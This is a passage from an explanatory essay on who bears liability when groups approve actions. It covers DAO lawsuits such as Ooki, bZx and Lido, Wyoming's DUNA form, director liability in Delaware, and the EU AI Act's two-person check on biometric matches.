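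Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so Judge William Orrick assumed the facts in the complaint were true and entered a default judgment on 8 June 2023. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which the relevant statute counts as a "person", and ordered it to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. The order also banned further violations and required the removal of the DAO's website.

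The judgment against the Ooki DAO made no member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, although a lawyer told the outlet that the CFTC could still pursue individuals. Ifrah Law explains in *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* that the regulator's theory was that people join the association when they vote their tokens. The law firm Kramer Levin, in *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, doubts that the court meant this to be the test of who is liable, because the court discussed membership while deciding whether the CFTC had properly delivered the lawsuit to the DAO.

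In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered a broader theory of membership. In November 2021 a hacker tricked a developer at bZx DAO, Ooki's predecessor, into opening an infected document, obtained the developer's keys and stole about $55 million. Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. The DAO had voted for a compensation plan, but the users said full repayment would take thousands of years.

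California law treats two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners as a general partnership, whether or not they meant to form one. Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the entire debt from any one of them. That partner must then try to recover the others' shares. On 27 March 2023 the court ruled that the users had plausibly described such a partnership among all holders of the DAO's tokens. It let the claims against two investment firms continue but dismissed those against two companies that, on the facts alleged, had held no tokens. The defendants argued that making every holder liable without limit would radically expand partnership law. The judge answered that the DAO's creators could have registered a company with limited liability but chose not to.

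Users complained that the DAO had left two of its three systems badly protected after attacks that preceded the bZx theft. No vote had approved the theft. If holding a token is enough to make someone a partner, abstaining does not protect a holder from liability, and neither does voting for better security and losing.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered a narrower group. Lido pools its users' ether and earns fees by staking it, which means putting it up as security to help run the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO because Lido had never registered the tokens as securities, and he also sued four investment firms as its partners.

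Lido had no agreed way to answer a lawsuit. The court ruled in June 2024 that Samuels had properly notified the DAO through public postings, which gave it 14 days to respond. Token holders voted on *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a proposal on Lido's forum to pay a company called Dolphin CL up to 200,000 DAI, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to argue that the DAO was not a legal entity. Holders of 51.2 million tokens, about 5% of the billion the founders had created, voted in favour. Dolphin then told the court that Lido was autonomous software and that its votes were only "polls". Judge Vince Chhabria was not persuaded, because the complaint described an organization that made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people.

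On 18 November 2024 the judge let the case against the DAO and three of the firms proceed. Samuels argued that the partners are those able to take a meaningful part in running the business, and the firms' own statements helped support this. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would contribute as a "governance participant". Dragonfly had voted to sell itself more tokens and said it looked forward to being more active. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, and a post on Lido's site praised what it could bring to governance. The judge dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged that it did anything except buy tokens.

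| | Ooki | bZx | Lido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | A regulator | Users who lost money in a hack | A buyer of tokens |
| Stage | Default judgment | Motion to dismiss | Motion to dismiss |
| Theory of who belongs to the DAO | Those who vote | Everyone who holds a token | Those able to take a meaningful part in management |
| Token holders ordered to pay | None | None | None |

A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the facts the plaintiff alleges, if true, would be enough to win. Chhabria expressly left open whether evidence would show a Lido partnership made up of the founders alone, everyone who had voted, or everyone who held a token. An approval gate raises the question of whether someone is liable for voting yes to a particular harmful proposal, and none of the three decisions held anyone liable on that basis.

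The Ooki judgment ended the CFTC's case in that court, but the status of the two private lawsuits in 2026 is uncertain. The bZx plaintiffs had until 10 April 2023 to amend their complaint, according to The Block's *DAO token holders are plausibly liable, judge rules in bZx class action*. The most recent article in Law360's list of its coverage, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al*, dates from January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead the suit for the investors. That is weak evidence of the case's status, since litigation can continue for years without news coverage.

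### Legal forms that protect voters

DAOs can avoid the partnership rule by adopting a legal form with limited liability. Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming had passed laws for this purpose by April 2023, according to the law firm Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners*. Wyoming's earlier law let a DAO register as a limited liability company. In 2024 the state added the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA), a form meant for large and changing memberships.

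A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It may still run a business, but must use the profits for that purpose and cannot pay them out as dividends. It may pay members reasonably for their services, including governance work. The association can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its debts belong to the association alone, so a creditor cannot pursue people merely because they are members. As with other kinds of limited liability, members are still liable for their own wrongs, such as knowingly helping a thief.

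Nouns, which spends a shared treasury on projects its members propose, was an early adopter of the DUNA, and Uniswap's token holders approved one in September 2025. The form makes a DAO's members harder to sue, but the DAO itself becomes easier to sue because a victim has a recognized defendant with a treasury. The DAO also has someone to send to court without a rushed vote like Lido's.

### Liability and the reason to read

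Personal liability probably gives token holders more reason to sell their tokens than to read proposals. Suppose that the stolen $2 million belonged to a DAO's customers, and that the DAO's 10,000 equal token holders are all partners. If the customers are equally likely to pursue any holder, each holder loses as much on average as when a thief takes the DAO's own money, so reading a proposal is still worth less than two cents. A holder who votes against the theft is still liable, because partners owe the partnership's debts however they voted, but selling the tokens ends the holder's exposure to future thefts.

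By contrast, a large investment firm that everyone can identify may have to pay the whole $2 million if it is the only partner worth suing, so preventing a theft saves it $20,000 per proposal on average. A firm with 10% of the votes will also often have enough influence to act on what it reads. Joint and several liability therefore gives rich, identifiable holders a strong reason to be careful, but gives small or anonymous holders almost none.

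It also gives visible token holders a reason to keep quiet. After the Lido ruling, Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, warned in The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* that even posting in a forum could be enough to create liability. Jennings works for one of the defendants' businesses, and his claim goes further than the ruling, which relied on the combination of large purchases and declared plans to govern. But the worry has some basis, because the case against Andreessen Horowitz drew partly on an opinion it had expressed about Lido's direction, while Robot Ventures, whose involvement was barely described in the complaint, was dismissed from the case. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a client to hold tokens and say nothing. Researchers could test how common this is by comparing large holders'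 voting before and after November 2024, in DAOs with and without limited liability.

Limited liability removes voters' reason to hide their identities, but it also gives them less reason to read a proposal before approving it. Large token holders still have some reason to read it, because their tokens lose value if a DUNA (decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association) has to pay the customers from its treasury.

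The same choice arose in company law long before DAOs existed. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union personally liable for approving the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Many people feared that sensible people would refuse to serve on boards, and the next year the Delaware legislature allowed companies to shield directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Shareholders can vote carelessly and lose no more than their investment.

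Shareholders need not read every contract because directors have a legal duty to look after the company, and a court can examine how they did it. A DAO that adopts limited liability without giving anyone a comparable duty protects its voters but has nobody in the directors' role. For the common fund, a better arrangement would protect ordinary voters and give the duty to whoever agrees to review the agent's transfers for pay.

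### Two people under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act instead specifies who must check an AI system's results. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people. The organization using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

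The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as passport gates. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law may also set aside the requirement for a double check on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of this technology, so much of the article's effect depends on how often governments use this exception.

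The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for this requirement. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves it to 2 December 2027. So there is no body of experience yet on how well the double check works.

The word "separately" matters because a count of votes doesn't show whether the second person checked independently. If the second person only sees that a colleague has confirmed the match, the check resembles the primed checks in hospitals, which caught no more errors than one nurse alone. The Act's explanatory notes leave some room for such a check. Under them, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. But a log can show two entries at different times even if neither person compared the faces. An organization that takes the requirement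 seriously would hide the first person's answer until the second has given theirs.

Competence is also a condition of Condorcet's jury theorem. Training can prepare reviewers for the ways a particular system fails and for the tendency to trust its output too readily, a danger that Article 14 mentions by name. Authority means that a reviewer's refusal stops the action. If a manager routinely overrides a junior employee's refusals, the employee's sign-off provides no protection. A token vote has none of these requirements, and a multisig has them only if the organization adds them.

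The article sets a minimum number of confirmations but does not state what follows a refusal, which matters for an approval gate. If a fund copied the rule and let any two of five reviewers confirm a transfer, three could refuse without effect, so the arrangement, like Drift's 2-of-5 threshold, could stop fewer thefts than a single reviewer. Requiring two assigned reviewers to both confirm, with no substitute for one who refuses, gives much better protection. Anyone borrowing the rule should therefore assign both reviewers before either has answered.

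Organizations bear the consequences of a breach. The maker or user of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). The two people who confirmed a false match answer to their employer, as the treasurer would. But an investigator can identify them, because the Act requires the system's logs to record who verified each result.

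### What an investigator would find

Group approvals leave very different records behind. If the $2 million went to a thief, an investigator would typically find the following:

| | Token vote | Multisig | Signed approvals by named officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved | Addresses and their number of votes | Addresses, often of known people | Names and roles |
| Who refused | Addresses that voted no | Usually nothing | Signed refusals, if the system keeps them |
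| What they approved | The proposal's code and description | The transaction's code | A fingerprint of the exact action |
| What they examined | Forum comments, at best | Usually nothing | Times of opening and signing, if recorded |

A public token vote records exactly how each address voted, but it may not show who was behind the address. European Central Bank researchers could not identify over a third of the top voters they studied. The people behind a multisig can usually be identified, and signed approvals modelled on EP-QUORUM preserve their refusals as well as their names.

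Refusals matter in law as well as in the experiments on blame. Under Delaware's company statute, directors who approve an unlawful dividend are jointly and severally liable for it, but a director who dissented can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes. An approval gate that discards refusals would take that defence away from a careful approver and keep investigators from learning that someone had seen a warning sign.

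The last row of the table is the weakest for every kind of group. The signatures at Bybit, for example, did not record the false page that the signers saw. An organization can fill this gap cheaply by storing a copy of what each approver saw where neither the agent nor the supplier of the display can alter it.

Identifying who approved an action does not guarantee that a court can penalize them. Samuels could name Lido's three founders, but one lived in Cyprus, another lived on the Cocos (Keeling) Islands, and the whereabouts of the third were unknown. Apparently none of them could be brought before an American court, which is one reason the investment firms became the targets. In the Ooki case, by contrast, the CFTC obtained a penalty and the removal of a website without making any voter pay, because companies that host websites obey court orders even when a DAO does not reply. A judgment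 may also produce nothing. When a federal judge in Texas ruled against a decentralized exchange that had ignored an online summons, Corso (2025) reported in *Texas Court Rules Against Unresponsive Crypto DAO* that it was unclear who would pay any penalty.

Software can sometimes penalize approvers whose identities are unknown. Approvers might have to deposit money that they forfeit if an arbitrator finds that they carelessly approved a theft. This works wherever the approvers live, but the penalty can't exceed the deposit. Five approvers who each deposited $10,000 would lose $50,000 in total, which is little deterrent if the thief has offered to share $2 million with them.

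A named treasurer under a local court's jurisdiction is easy to trace and dismiss, and can go to prison for fraud, but is unlikely to have $2 million to repay the fund. To recover its money, the fund would need insurance against the treasurer's dishonesty or mistakes. The insurer would have its own reason to ask who reads the agent's proposals, and could refuse to cover a fund where nobody does.
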